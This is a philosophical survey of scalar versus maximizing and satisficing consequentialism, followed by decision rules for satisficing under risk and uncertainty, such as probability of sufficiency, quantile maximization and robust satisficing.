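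Tobia replies that Zeus may have taken the comparisons into account and still have no preference. Under the first option Jones does better by 10 points and Smith does worse by 10, so the differences cancel out. Rightness would not cancel out, because if it had any weight of its own, two right acts would count for more than one right act.

This answers Lang's case, but Tobia also makes a point that helps defenders of rightness. He says that a fact Zeus can ignore may simply be irrelevant to his decision, as it is irrelevant that everyone in Washington would do better to give more. Defenders of rightness could likewise say that Smith's duty concerns Smith and not the person persuading him. Sinhababu supports scalar consequentialism but drops the argument from persuasion for much the same reason. He agrees with Lang that a persuader's preferences don't reveal the moral value of the options.

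### Whether rightness matters to the agent

Kagan also thinks that Smith's duty matters mainly to Smith. He first repairs the example, which makes little sense for a maximizer. If Jones would do more good by giving 12 percent than 11, his duty can't be to give only 10. Kagan therefore supposes that Jones would do the most good by giving 15 percent and Smith by giving 10, and that anything less isn't good enough by a satisficer's standard either. Smith is still choosing between 9 and 10 percent, and Jones between 11 and 12.

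Kagan agrees that an outsider has no more reason to persuade Smith than Jones. He even accepts that, for a consequentialist, the fact that an act is required is not an extra reason to do it. But he says this fact is important to the agent because it means the reasons he already has are decisive. Someone who acts against decisive reasons makes a mistake, and Smith should care whether he is making one.

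Norcross answers with a case from his book. A utilitarian wakes up with a hangover and remembers that he faced two decisions the day before. In one he was inclined toward A, but B was his best option, better than A by 10 units of pleasure. In the other he was inclined toward C, but D was better by 11 units. D was only second best, after E, which he had definitely ruled out. He knows that a friend talked him into the better option in one of the two cases, but can't remember which. Norcross says the utilitarian should hope it was D, even though he would then have done the right thing in neither case. The same holds if D was better than C by only 10.01 units.

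The case shows that rightness makes no difference to what the man should hope he does himself, not only to what he should hope others do. But Kagan could agree and still say that choosing D when E was available was a mistake, whereas choosing B would not have been. The dispute then depends on what "mistake" adds to the ranking of options. If it means only that a better option was available, it adds nothing. If it means that the man acted against decisive reasons, Kagan needs to explain what makes reasons decisive.

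For Kagan, a requirement settles how someone who "perfectly conforms to morality" would act. In his reply, Norcross says that if this means acting on the strongest moral reasons, he thinks his arguments against maximizing apply again, and if it means something else, he wants to know what. Kagan has given no independent test, although Norcross hasn't shown that there couldn't be one.

Lawlor says the equal-steps argument shows only that consequentialists don't care about permissibility, not that no acts are impermissible. Someone who isn't a consequentialist might count this indifference as a fault in the theory. At most, Lawlor grants that scalar consequentialism is the most honest form of consequentialism, because its proponents don't pretend to care about permissibility.

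Chappell doubts that Norcross and the maximizers disagree much in substance. Both hold that doing the most good would be best, and no sensible maximizer wants to censure people for falling slightly short. He treats the two theories as different ways of saying the same thing, and thinks Norcross's is probably better because it makes clear that the last step up to the best act has no special importance.

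### The word "right"

Norcross thinks people can keep using the word "right." On his contextual account, an act counts as right if it meets the standard set by the conversation in which it is being judged. One group of speakers can therefore truly call a rescue right while a group with a stricter standard truly calls the same rescue wrong.

Kagan finds it baffling that a scalar consequentialist offers an account of rightness at all. In some passages, Norcross says that consequentialists should not use the notions of right and wrong, which seems to rule out every account of rightness, including his own. In others, he says only that these notions are not fundamental. That is consistent with his account, but Kagan thinks maximizers and satisficers could say it too. They could accept that the ranking is the core of consequentialism and then add a rule about rightness, so on this reading Norcross's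 view is much less radical than it seems.

Norcross replies that his account is about the word "right", not about rightness itself. Maximizers and satisficers believe that there is a single property of rightness and disagree about what it is, whereas he denies that there is any such property. He holds that the word refers to different properties in different conversations, much as "here" refers to different places. It may mean producing the most value in one conversation and doing no worse than people who lie beside a pond while children drown in another.

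Two of Rand's admirers might therefore speak truly when they tell each other that it is permissible to stay where they are. Norcross says this does not endorse their inaction. It is true in any conversation that saving the children would have been much better, and that it would have been better if the two had been inclined to call their inaction wrong. People can change a conversation's standards, and he regards this as one way of doing good.

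This reply removes the contradiction, because a person can consistently deny that there is a property of rightness and explain how sentences containing the word "right" can be true. But it doesn't show why anyone should care whether those sentences are true. Chappell points out that if somebody defined "God" as love, many sentences about God would become true without having any religious significance. He also worries about "harm," which Norcross treats the same way. If people are entitled to resent those who harm them, and what counts as harm depends on the conversation, then whether a victim is entitled to resent someone could depend on who is talking about the case.

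Norcross also rejects a quicker argument for maximizing, that "right" simply means "supported by the strongest moral reasons." If it did, people who believe in supererogatory acts would misunderstand the word, which he finds highly implausible. Kagan answers that the maximizer's claim could be true without being true by definition, just as water is H₂O although the word "water" doesn't mean that. Norcross agrees and says he was attacking only the claim about meaning.

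### Keeping right and wrong as matters of degree

Norcross considered a less drastic proposal in 2006. Consequentialists could say that right and wrong come in degrees, and that wrong shades into right at some point, perhaps a fuzzy one. The obvious point is where bad acts become good ones, but then "right" and "wrong" would be redundant with "good" and "bad".

He also doubts that consequentialists can say which acts are good. In a case Chappell describes, an agent has ten buttons numbered 0 to 9, and each button kills the number of people shown on it. If the agent presses none, ten people will die. Pressing 9 leads to a better outcome than doing nothing, but nobody would call it a good act when the agent could have pressed 0.

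Sinhababu defends a version of this proposal. He thinks it would be extreme to deny that anything is right or wrong, and that Norcross's reasoning doesn't require it. The fact that a building is tall consists in nothing more than its height, but it is still a fact. In the same way, an act's rightness can consist in the goodness of its consequences. Sinhababu also thinks the cutoff for calling an act simply "right" partly depends on what the act is compared with. A seven-story building is tall in a small town but not in midtown Manhattan. Similarly, if Toby gives 40 percent of his income to charity, he acts rightly compared with what most people give, but this seems less clear when the only alternative under discussion is giving 50 percent.

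Sinhababu starts from the degrees of rightness that people already recognize, instead of inferring them from degrees of goodness. In his example, Betsy promises to watch a documentary about Stalin's purges with her friend Daniel, but she stays home and plays video games while he watches it alone. This is wrong, but burgling his house during the film would be worse, and so would keeping her promise and then blowing up the theater. The moral gap between breaking the promise and bombing the theater is far larger than the gap between keeping the promise and breaking it. Sinhababu concludes that a theory that only sorts her options into right and wrong leaves out most of what matters.

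He turns this into a challenge for some of consequentialism's rivals. An all-or-nothing property can't explain a full range of degrees, even though a sharp cutoff can turn degrees into an all-or-nothing property, as in the long jump. On one test from Kant, an act is wrong if the principle behind it leads to a contradiction when everyone follows it. A principle either leads to a contradiction or doesn't, so the test can't explain why some wrong acts are worse than others. A theory on which an act is wrong just because it is a theft has the same trouble explaining why it is worse to steal a child's favorite stuffed animal than one she hardly notices. Consequentialists can point to how much more the child suffers.

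This is a good argument against those rivals, but it doesn't rule out a sharp line between right and wrong. Kagan's maximizer can agree that bombing the theater is far more wrong than skipping the film, and still hold that Betsy had to do the best thing she could. A continuous scale can have an important threshold, as temperature does at the boiling point of water.

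## Whether a scalar theory can guide action or make demands

A scalar consequentialist can tell the flood volunteer how much better each of her plans is than the next, but not whether she may settle for plan B. Norcross anticipated in 2006 that people would find this unsatisfying, since knowing how good her options are doesn't tell her what morality requires. Some critics object that the ranking gives her too little guidance, and others that the theory includes no demands and so reduces morality to advice.

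### The ranking as a guide

Lawlor grants that a scalar theory can guide action to some extent, but he thinks Norcross is wrong to say that dropping the word "ought" would do little damage. He also doubts that Norcross can always drop it. If someone has no competing reasons, such as a danger to herself, Lawlor says Norcross can't plausibly deny that she ought to do what she has most moral reason to do. He credits this point to Andrew Williams. Lang similarly argues that utilitarians can't easily avoid duties and requirements once they admit that the value of outcomes gives people reasons to act.

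Slote raised the worry about guidance when he first set out the scalar view. According to Chappell, Slote replied that other theories also leave choices open whenever they permit more than one act, and that a ranking gives plenty of guidance to a person who always prefers the morally better option. A ranking does not help someone who wants to do only the least that morality requires, but Chappell suggests that the problem may then lie with that person rather than with the theory.

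McElwee (2022), in *Right and Wrong*, also rejects the complaint about guidance, as he did in a 2010 reply to Lawlor. A scalar consequentialist who talks about reasons can tell the volunteer which plan she has most reason to choose, which is one of the main things people mean by "ought." The scalar consequentialist can also advise her if she isn't going to choose that plan. McElwee compares this to a consumer magazine, which would be little use to a reader who can't afford the best car if it didn't tell her which was next best. The scalar consequentialist likewise recommends A most strongly and B next, and doesn't withdraw the first recommendation if she rejects it.

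Maximizers accept the same ranking and can give the same second-best advice, so this is no advantage over them, but it does answer the complaint. It also goes some way toward Lawlor's position, since a scalar consequentialist who uses "ought" in McElwee's sense can say that the volunteer ought to choose A. Norcross resists even this, writing in *Morality by Degrees* that a person may have more moral reason to do one act than any other without its being true that she ought to do it. He must therefore mean something stronger by "ought" than "has most reason to," and his other critics want to keep this stronger meaning.

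### What obligation adds to advice

McElwee's own complaint, which he calls the force objection, is that a scalar consequentialist can never say that anyone must do anything. If the volunteer has an obligation to help, helping is more than a highly recommended option. McElwee explains the difference by the emotions that go with obligation. If she fails to help without an excuse, both blame from others and her own guilt are warranted. These emotions also deter people in advance, so someone who imagines walking away from a child drowning in a pond, or cheating a friend, feels a barrier against doing it. A ranking of acts does not specify when such feelings are appropriate, so McElwee concludes that scalar consequentialists offer enough guidance about what to do but none about what to feel.

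The link with blame would also explain why people call one act more wrong than another but seldom call one act more right than another. McElwee suggests that this is because an act can deserve more or less blame, but there are no degrees of deserving no blame. If so, Sinhababu's proposal to treat both right and wrong as matters of degree works only for wrong.

Consequentialists have often asked people to give up parts of common-sense morality, and blame could be one of them. McElwee gives three reasons against giving up blame. Blame restrains antisocial behavior, so a campaign to eliminate it would probably have bad results. People probably couldn't stop blaming each other. And outrage at the actions of Nazi Germany seems warranted whether or not it does any good. Norcross could accept the first two reasons, because they show only that blaming people is useful or unavoidable. He would resist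 the third, because it relies on the gut feelings he distrusts.

McElwee also argues from Norcross's own claims. Norcross holds that the moral status of anything, from an act to a character trait, depends entirely on its consequences. He also says that people should care how good or bad the world is. If caring about the world would make it worse in some situation, the first claim implies that people shouldn't care, which contradicts the second. McElwee thinks the best way to resolve this is to accept that concern can be a fitting response to suffering regardless of its effects, just as Norcross already accepts that a belief can fit the evidence regardless of its effects.

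This argument makes it hard for Norcross to reject every kind of fitting attitude, but he could accept that suffering merits concern and still doubt that people merit blame. In his 2025 reply to critics, Norcross says he tries to rely only on the most general judgments of this kind, such as that pain is bad. But he needs a reason to stop there, and his worry about the influence of the powerful seems to apply to concern as well as to blame, since people in power have often taught their subjects whose suffering to ignore.

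Norcross's contextual account of the word "right" doesn't enable a scalar theory to make demands either. On this account, a right act is one that is "at least as good as the appropriate alternative", which McElwee points out is still only a comparison. Norcross expects the standard in most conversations to depend on how difficult, risky or self-sacrificing an act would be, but satisficers use the same features to decide when someone deserves blame for doing too little. McElwee asks why these features should matter only when we discuss the meaning of words. McElwee also thinks that if a group of strict maximizers agree that a passerby had to save all ten people from a burning building, at terrible risk to himself, the rest of us should say that they are mistaken.

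### Reasons that command

In her contribution to the 2025 symposium, Elinor Mason separates two claims in Norcross's book. She accepts that no sharp line divides right from wrong, but rejects the claim that morality makes no demands. She thinks demands can vary in force. A mother may tell her children that they must do their homework and that they must not accept friend requests from strangers, and mean both, but the second much more seriously. Mason thinks conscience works the same way. A person may feel that she must be kinder to her difficult mother-in-law, and feel much more strongly that she must tell the truth about a colleague who is harassing students.

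Mason compares morality, as Norcross sees it, to a doctor who explains the options and leaves the decision to the patient. That is the right approach with an adult who refuses a lifesaving operation, because she has authority over her own life. But if the patient is an unconscious child whose parents refuse the operation, the doctor must save the child and the parents must not interfere. Mason says that the reasons in the child's case command, and that people deserve blame only for ignoring reasons that command. If no reasons commanded, acting immorally would be like eating cornflakes when one could have had a gourmet meal, and no one could be blamed for it.

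Norcross replies that the reasons for saving the child may just be so much stronger than the reasons for giving way to the parents that people experience them as commands. He also denies that he can only shrug, because calling an act vastly worse than an alternative is already condemning it. He suspects that part of the disagreement is about the word "demand."

The strength of the reasons alone can't explain Mason's contrast. The adult also has a very strong reason to accept the operation, and a consequentialist has no general ground for valuing her life less than the child's. Norcross therefore needs his further point that people have good reason to encourage different attitudes toward the choices adults make for themselves and those they make for children. A society that lets parents refuse such operations would be much worse than one that doesn't. Mason would object that a law against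 such refusals is good only because the doctor already has a duty to save the child. But an act-consequentialist should probably side with Norcross, because Mason's contrast depends on the adult's authority over her own life, which is not a fact about how good the outcomes are.

Mason has a stronger argument when she says that many maximizers have given up demands without noticing. She uses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can prescribe a drug that will relieve a patient's symptoms without curing him. She also has two other drugs, one that would cure him completely and one that would kill him, but she doesn't know which is which. If the right act is the one with the best actual outcome, the right act is to prescribe the cure. Yet nobody would demand that she risk killing him, and she would deserve blame if she did. A maximizer who defines rightness by actual outcomes therefore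 says only which act would be best, much as Norcross does. To make a demand of the doctor, he would have to consider what she knows.

### Whether a theory without demands can demand too much

A theory that makes no demands can't make excessive ones, so scalar consequentialists seem to have a complete answer to the demandingness objection. Case argues that this depends on what makes a theory demanding. One possible measure is the burden of the acts the theory requires, but Case prefers another, on which a theory is demanding if it implies that people have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things. He imagines an onerous, useless law that nobody enforces or has bothered to repeal. The law requires a great deal, but nobody would worry about it in the way philosophers worry about maximizing consequentialism.

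Norcross has said that the badness of an outcome gives people as much reason to avoid producing it as the wrongness of producing it would. Case builds an argument on this:

1. Scalar consequentialism gives people as much reason to avoid murdering for profit as maximizing consequentialism does.
2. Maximizing consequentialism gives them a decisive reason to avoid it.
3. So scalar consequentialism also gives them a decisive reason to avoid it.
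4. Scalar consequentialism gives them the same reason to donate all their disposable income to famine relief.
5. So scalar consequentialism gives them a decisive reason to donate it all.

By Case's measure, the scalar theory is then just as demanding as the maximizing one. Its defenders could answer that moral reasons don't always outweigh personal ones, but maximizers could say the same.

He extends the argument to satisficing. Suppose Sally has no duty to buy Susan a birthday present but is choosing between two that cost the same, and one would give Susan 25 more units of pleasure. Satisficers and scalar consequentialists agree that that present is better, and by how much. They disagree only about options below the threshold, which satisficers call wrong and scalar consequentialists call very bad. If calling an option wrong adds no further reason against it, the two theories agree in every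 case about what Sally has most reason to do.

An obvious objection is that maximizers expose people to blame. McElwee describes someone who gives away very large amounts of her money and time, but less than she could. Maximizers must say that she acts wrongly, which suggests that she deserves blame. Case replies by imagining two theories that agree on the total strength of Sam's reasons for doing something, and differ only in whether he would deserve blame for not doing it. If deserving blame is a burden Sam has reason to avoid, the theory on which he deserves it gives him an extra reason to act, so the totals match only if the other theory includes a different reason of equal strength. The more carefully Case thinks about such a pair, the less clear it seems to him that one theory is more demanding.

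This reply assumes that two theories can differ in how demanding they are only if they differ in the strength of the reasons they give, which Case's opponents deny. His example of the unenforced law doesn't establish that assumption. The law may seem undemanding because it gives nobody a good reason to obey, as Case thinks, or because nobody will be criticized for ignoring it. Case concludes only that the alternatives to maximizing need additional, controversial assumptions to count as less demanding, and anyone who ties wrongness to blame already accepts such an assumption.

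Whether a scalar theory answers people's objection to maximizing depends on what the objection is. A man who wants to spend $100 on new shoes may be troubled to hear that he has much stronger reason to give the money away, and a scalar consequentialist tells him the same thing. If he is troubled instead by being told that he acts wrongly, a scalar consequentialist won't say that, but also can't say it of a millionaire who gives nothing. McElwee finds this at least as counterintuitive as the extreme demands of maximizing.

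### Deontic pluralism

Chappell suggests that the three theories can all be true, because they answer different questions. He calls this deontic pluralism, meaning that words such as "right" and "ought" have several legitimate senses.

| Question | Type of answer | Answer for the flood volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| What does she have most reason to do? | Maximizing | Choose plan A |
| What is she obliged to do? | Satisficing | Choose at least plan B, if choosing C would show too little concern for others |
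| How strong are her reasons? | Scalar | 10 for A over B, 30 for B over C, 60 for C over D |

On this view, a person is obligated only to show the minimal decency needed to avoid blame, so the volunteer does nothing wrong by choosing B, although she has more reason to choose A.

The main alternative is that all three theories are about a single, indefinable kind of wrongness, which Derek Parfit called "mustn't-be-done." Chappell thinks this idea fits badly with consequentialism. Without a connection to blame or to the balance of reasons, wrongness is open to Norcross's charge that any cutoff is arbitrary. Chappell would also expect a person's reasons to jump in strength at the cutoff, which they don't if only the value of outcomes matters.

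The best option is an ideal to aspire to, but minimal decency matters more when people judge each other. They object to indecent behavior but seldom feel entitled to ask exactly how much a neighbor gave to charity. Minimal decency also gives people a standard to hold themselves to when they fall short of the ideal, as everyone regularly does.

Deontic pluralism removes much of the conflict between the theories. It preserves Norcross's ranking, lets maximizers say that falling short of the best is a kind of mistake, and answers McElwee's force objection. But Norcross can still deny that anyone deserves blame in a sense that belongs in fundamental moral theory, in which case the satisficing answer only describes useful social practices. The combined view may also be as demanding as maximizing by Case's measure, since Chappell encourages consequentialists to claim that people have most reason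 overall, not just most moral reason, to do what is best.

Critics can also question whether a standard based on blame gives the right answers about killing, since act-consequentialism does not distinguish killing from letting die. Chappell answers that killers are usually vividly aware of their victims, whereas few people think about the strangers whom a donation would have saved. Ignoring a vivid need shows less concern for others than ignoring one that is easy to overlook, so killing is usually more blameworthy. He accepts that watching a child drown in a pond is comparable to killing, because the child's need is just as vivid. Killers who are not aware of their victims are harder for him to explain. A factory owner who dumps poison in a river may never think about the people downstream, but few would excuse him for that reason.

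The question of guidance also remains partly open. When the volunteer asks what she ought to do, Chappell can answer "A" in one sense and "at least B" in another, and he doubts that her question has a single fixed meaning. She could also aim for any standard in the continuous range between these two. She could ask which target it would be best to adopt, given the results, but Chappell regards the answer as practical advice with no special authority. He can tell her that it would be better to do better, but he doesn't think any further standard settles how high she should aim.

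## Thresholds under risk

A satisficer has to apply her threshold before she knows how her act will turn out. If she judges acts by their actual outcomes, luck can make almost anything permissible. In the version of Frank Jackson's example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a doctor is treating a patient for a minor skin complaint. She could choose at random between the cure and the lethal drug, and she would act permissibly if she happened to cure him. A satisficer's threshold therefore has to apply to something she can assess in advance.

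A satisficer could apply a threshold to risky options in two ways. An expected-value rule permits an option if its expected value reaches the threshold. A probability rule permits an option if the chance that its outcome reaches the threshold (its probability of sufficiency) is high enough. The table shows the results of both rules for four options, with a threshold of 50 and a required probability of 0.9.

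| Option | Expected value | Probability of at least 50 | Expected-value rule | Probability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a sure 60 | 60 | 1 | Permissible | Permissible |
| B: an even chance of 0 or 200 | 100 | 0.5 | Permissible | Wrong |
| C: a 1 percent chance of 10,000, otherwise 0 | 100 | 0.01 | Permissible | Wrong |
| D: a 95 percent chance of 50, a 5 percent chance of −10,000 | −452.5 | 0.95 | Wrong | Permissible |

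Jackson's case doesn't help anyone choose between the rules. If a cure is worth 100 and the patient's death −10,000, picking one of the two risky drugs has an expected value of −4,950 and a 0.5 chance of success, so both rules forbid it.

The expected-value rule ignores how an option's value is spread over its possible outcomes. C yields nothing 99 times in 100, but it passes as easily as B because its prize is so large. A one-in-a-million chance of 100 million would pass too. This implication is hard to accept for anyone who likes satisficing because she wants a decent result and doesn't much care about a spectacular one.

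The probability rule ignores how far an outcome lies above or below the threshold. It would still permit D if the possible loss were 10 million instead of 10,000, but it forbids an option with an 89 percent chance of 50 and an 11 percent chance of 49, even though the worse outcome is only just below the threshold. If an act's value is its expected value, the rule also violates the condition that any act more valuable than a permissible one must be permissible, because it permits D but forbids B and C, which have higher expected values.

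Requiring an option to pass both tests leaves only A. But a gamble with a 95 percent chance of 12,000 and a 5 percent chance of −10,000 would also pass both, since its expected value is 10,900. Someone who wants to rule out disasters needs a further limit, such as no more than a 1 percent chance of anything below −1,000, and has to justify both of those numbers.

### The probability of sufficiency as a utility function

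The probability rule needs a fallback for cases where no option has a 0.9 chance of success, and the obvious one is to take the option with the best chance. Someone who always did this would be maximizing an expectation. Let the utility of an outcome x be

u(x) = 1 if x ≥ 50, and u(x) = 0 if x < 50.

The graph of this function is flat except for a single step at 50. An option's expected utility is then

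1 × P(x ≥ 50) + 0 × P(x < 50) = P(x ≥ 50),

which is its probability of sufficiency. The four options score 1, 0.5, 0.01 and 0.95.

So the probability rule is the expected-value rule with this utility function in place of value and 0.9 in place of 50. Maximizing the probability of sufficiency is still maximizing, and an AI agent designed to do it would always have some reason to raise its chance of success further. The step function can't be a satisficing consequentialist's account of value, though, because it gives outcomes worth 50 and 200 the same score, and she still thinks the one worth 200 is better.

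In target-based decision theory, the threshold can be uncertain. In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) point out that a government contractor often has exact specifications to meet, but a commercial firm has to guess what its customers require. They suggest choosing the option most likely to meet the uncertain target T. The utility of an outcome x is then the probability that x is at least as good as T.

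Suppose the flood volunteer thinks the right threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. An outcome of 60 then has a utility of 0.6, and anything above 100 has a utility of 1. Option A scores 0.6, B scores 0.5, C scores 0.01 and D scores 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. Because the threshold is uncertain, utility now rises steadily from 0 to 100 instead of jumping at a single point, and D drops from second place to third.

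The translation also works in the other direction. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, start from an ordinary utility function that rises with the amount of money won. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it has all the properties of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the chance that an uncertain quantity is no greater than x. They can therefore read the expected utility of a gamble as the probability that it does at least as well as an independent, uncertain benchmark. On this reading, a risk-averse person is someone whose benchmark is most likely to be low. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest three interpretations of the benchmark, including a threshold that the person knows only imperfectly, but admit that none is completely convincing.

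Their doubts seem justified in the case of disasters. For the volunteer, losing 10,000 counts as no worse than getting 0, because neither could meet a target between 0 and 100. To count the loss as worse, she would have to give some probability to targets between −10,000 and 0, and so believe that losing, say, 5,000 might be good enough. This is mathematically possible, but it would be a strange belief for her to hold.

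The equivalence also depends on the target being independent of the option's results. In an example from Bordley and LiCalzi, an investor cares about the return on her shares, but the return she needs depends on inflation. A return of 5 percent may be enough when prices are stable and too little when they are rising fast, so no single utility function of the return represents her aim. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, treat expected utility as the special case in which the act and the benchmark are independent. Someone who sets her threshold by how much help is needed may well be outside that case, since a worse flood can both raise the need and make her plans less likely to work. A later paper, *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*, adds that thinking in terms of targets works well when outcomes differ in one respect but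 needs caution when they differ in several.

### Quantile maximization

The probability rule fixes a level of value and evaluates each option by its probability of reaching that level. A quantile maximizer instead fixes a probability and evaluates each option by the level of value at that quantile. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, describes a person who picks the option with the highest τ-quantile, for some τ between 0 and 1. For any τ above 0, the τ-quantile is the smallest value for which the chance of getting that value or less is at least τ. With τ = 0.5, this person compares medians, while an expected-value maximizer compares means.

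| Option | τ = 0.04 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| D | −10,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

At τ = 0.1, only A and D have quantiles of at least 50. They are also the two options that the probability rule permits, because, apart from borderline cases, an option has at least a 0.9 chance of reaching 50 exactly when its 0.1-quantile is at least 50. The quantile maximizer, however, prefers A to D because A's 0.1-quantile is higher.

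A quantile maximizer becomes bolder as τ rises. At τ = 0 she compares only the worst possible outcomes, and at τ = 1 only the best. Rostek notes that people who always looked at the worst outcome would never invest or drive, and presents intermediate quantiles as more moderate. Quantile maximization also requires only a ranking of outcomes, so someone could use it to choose between careers without assigning numerical values to the outcomes. Quantile maximizers differ from quantilizers, which choose at random from the top of a base distribution.

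A quantile maximizer doesn't need a threshold for outcomes, but her rule, like the probability rule, is insensitive to extreme outcomes. At τ = 0.1, D's possible loss makes no difference to her, however large it is. Lowering τ to 0.04 makes the loss affect her choice, but she would then ignore a loss with a 3 percent chance. Statisticians value this insensitivity when a few extreme observations would distort an average, but in D the extreme outcome matters most. Rostek advises against the method where the spread of outcomes is a concern.

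Quantiles are useful when most cases have to go well. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, mention that Amazon has optimized the 99.9 percent quantile for its cloud services, because a good average can hide many badly served customers. To maximize a quantile, their algorithm guesses a target and finds the plan most likely to reach it, which is the same as maximizing the expectation of a step-shaped utility function. If the probability of reaching the target is high enough, the algorithm raises the target, and otherwise it lowers it, halving the remaining range each time.

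### Repeated choices

Someone who faces ten independent choices, each with a 0.95 chance of success, has a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 chance of succeeding in all of them. If the required probability is 0.9, she may make any one of these choices, but a plan to make all ten falls below the threshold. For the whole plan to have a 0.9 chance, each choice would need a chance of about 0.99, or about 0.999 in a plan of a hundred choices.

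Repeating a bet that is bad on its own can also be a good plan. Suppose the results of ten choices add up, and the threshold for the total is 500.

| Option | Chance that one choice yields at least 50 | Chance that ten choices yield at least 500 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The probability rule forbids choosing B once but permits choosing it ten times, because three wins out of ten are enough. The reverse is true of D. The rule even permits C if someone can choose it a thousand times, because C then has about a 97 percent chance of averaging 50 or more. The expected-value rule gives the same result however many times the choice is repeated, since ten choices have ten times the expected value of one.

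A satisficer could judge only whole plans, but then she has to say how long a plan is. A driver who accepts a tiny risk on each trip takes thousands of trips in a lifetime. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* raises this problem for people who think that saving a life matters more than preventing any number of headaches. They will usually accept a small enough risk of death in a single choice if it prevents enough headaches. Over many such choices, some of the risks will surely end in deaths, yet running them still seems permissible. If so, the total risk over a lifetime can't be the only thing that counts.

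Judging the whole plan also works poorly once the plan has gone wrong. If the volunteer has chosen D nine times and lost 10,000 once, no tenth choice can bring the total up to 500. Her probability of sufficiency is zero whatever she does, so the rule gives her no reason to avoid losing another 10,000.

A rule can forbid a plan but later permit the choice it contains, even when the plan contains only one choice. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a project fails before its manager has to decide anything. If it survives, she can take a sure 60, or a gamble with a 93 percent chance of 200 and a 7 percent chance of nothing. At the outset, a plan to gamble has a 0.95 × 0.93 ≈ 0.88 chance of reaching 50, so the probability rule forbids it. Once the project has survived, the gamble has a 0.93 chance and the rule permits it. A quantile maximizer with τ = 0.1 would plan to take the 60 but choose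 the gamble if the project survived.

Gilbert and colleagues discuss three responses to such conflicts. The manager can choose afresh at each step, stick to the plan that looked best at the start, or look for a compromise that does fairly well from both points of view. They base their method on sticking to the plan, because choosing afresh can lead to a worse sequence of decisions. But a manager who sticks to the plan must turn down a gamble because of a danger that has already passed, even though the gamble is now the better option under her own rule.

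### Robust satisficing

All these rules need probabilities, and people often have no good way to find them. Daniel Ellsberg compared an urn holding 50 red and 50 black balls with one holding 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. In *What Makes a Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) think that many important decisions are more like the second urn. A seventeen-year-old choosing a college can score each one on features such as its biology department and social life, and weight the scores by how much she cares about each feature. But the scores may be wrong, her interests may change, and she can't say how likely either is. They argue that she should not invent probabilities just so she can maximize.

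"What Makes a Good Decision?" recommends robust satisficing instead of maximizing expected utility. A student choosing a college, for example, first decides what outcome would be satisfactory, then picks the college that would still be satisfactory under the widest range of errors in her estimates. If Brown has three biologists in the field she wants to study and Swarthmore has one, Brown can lose a professor and still suit her. Similarly, someone saving for retirement can ask which investments would provide $1 million under the widest range of conditions, instead of which have the highest expected return.

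Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory makes this precise. An option's robustness is the greatest amount of error it can absorb while its outcome stays good enough. Suppose the flood volunteer estimates that plan A will be worth 100 and plan B 90, but A depends more heavily on the forecast. If every unit of error in the forecast could cost A up to 10 points and B up to 4, their robustness at a threshold t is

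A: (100 − t) / 10, and B: (90 − t) / 4.

At a threshold of 80, A can tolerate 2 units of error and B can tolerate 2.5, so she should choose B. At a threshold of 88, A can tolerate 1.2 units and B only 0.5, so she should choose A. A higher threshold leaves less room for error under either option, so she has to rely more on her best estimate.

This gives the volunteer the kind of reason that Pettit demanded for choosing an option with a lower estimated value. She chooses B because it is more likely to turn out good enough despite her mistakes, or at least would remain good enough under bigger ones, and not merely because 90 is enough. In Tucker's terms this is motivated submaximization. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a robust satisficer still maximizes her confidence in a good enough outcome.

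They also go further than Simon, since they think that even a perfect calculator should satisfice if the information she needs doesn't exist. Their rule is to aim for a satisfactory result over as wide a range of conditions as possible. This differs from preparing for the worst case, which means seeking the least bad result in one condition, and people sometimes can't say what that condition is.

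It is less clear whether the method avoids probability. Schwartz and colleagues say that, under certain conditions, greater robustness means a greater probability of satisfaction, and Ben-Haim's lecture slides *Paradox of Choice* (2018) include a chapter on robust satisficing as a proxy for the probability of survival. In the flood example, suppose that the same error affects both plans and harms each as much as an error of that size can. Plan B then works whenever the error is at most 2.5 units and plan A only when it is at most 2, so the volunteer can tell that B is at least as likely to work without knowing how likely errors of different sizes are. But if the plans depend on different things, such as the weather and the number of helpers, she has to decide how many missing helpers equal one unit of error in the forecast. It is hard to see how she could do so sensibly without some idea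 of which errors are more likely.

### A norm for long-term policy

This problem is more serious for policies that will affect people for centuries. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) examines robust satisficing as a rule for such policies. It concentrates on Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organization RAND. Analysts simulate many possible futures and look for policies that perform reasonably well in most of them. In 2000, for example, David Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, and the two combined. They began with 1,611 sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate. The combination did better than taxes alone if severe climate damage and departures from standard economic assumptions were both at least moderately likely.

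Mogensen and Thorstad find the basic motivation appealing. A policy that is best according to one guess about the probabilities may be terrible according to others that fit the evidence equally well. Looking only at the most pessimistic guess doesn't solve this, because it gives one extreme view too much influence. But a rule that favors policies that do well in more possible futures needs a way to measure "more," and counting every future equally looks very much like treating them all as equally likely. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged in an early paper on robustness that their measure gives the same results as assigning equal probabilities and using the step function again, with a utility of 1 for acceptable outcomes and 0 for the rest.

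Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial answer. An analyst can test policies against many probability distributions instead of many futures, and count the distributions on which a policy's expected performance is good enough. If the evidence doesn't single out any distribution as correct, a measure over the distributions isn't the probability that one of them is true. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this will persuade. They also concede that this answer doesn't work for the usual method of counting futures, since exactly one future will come about.

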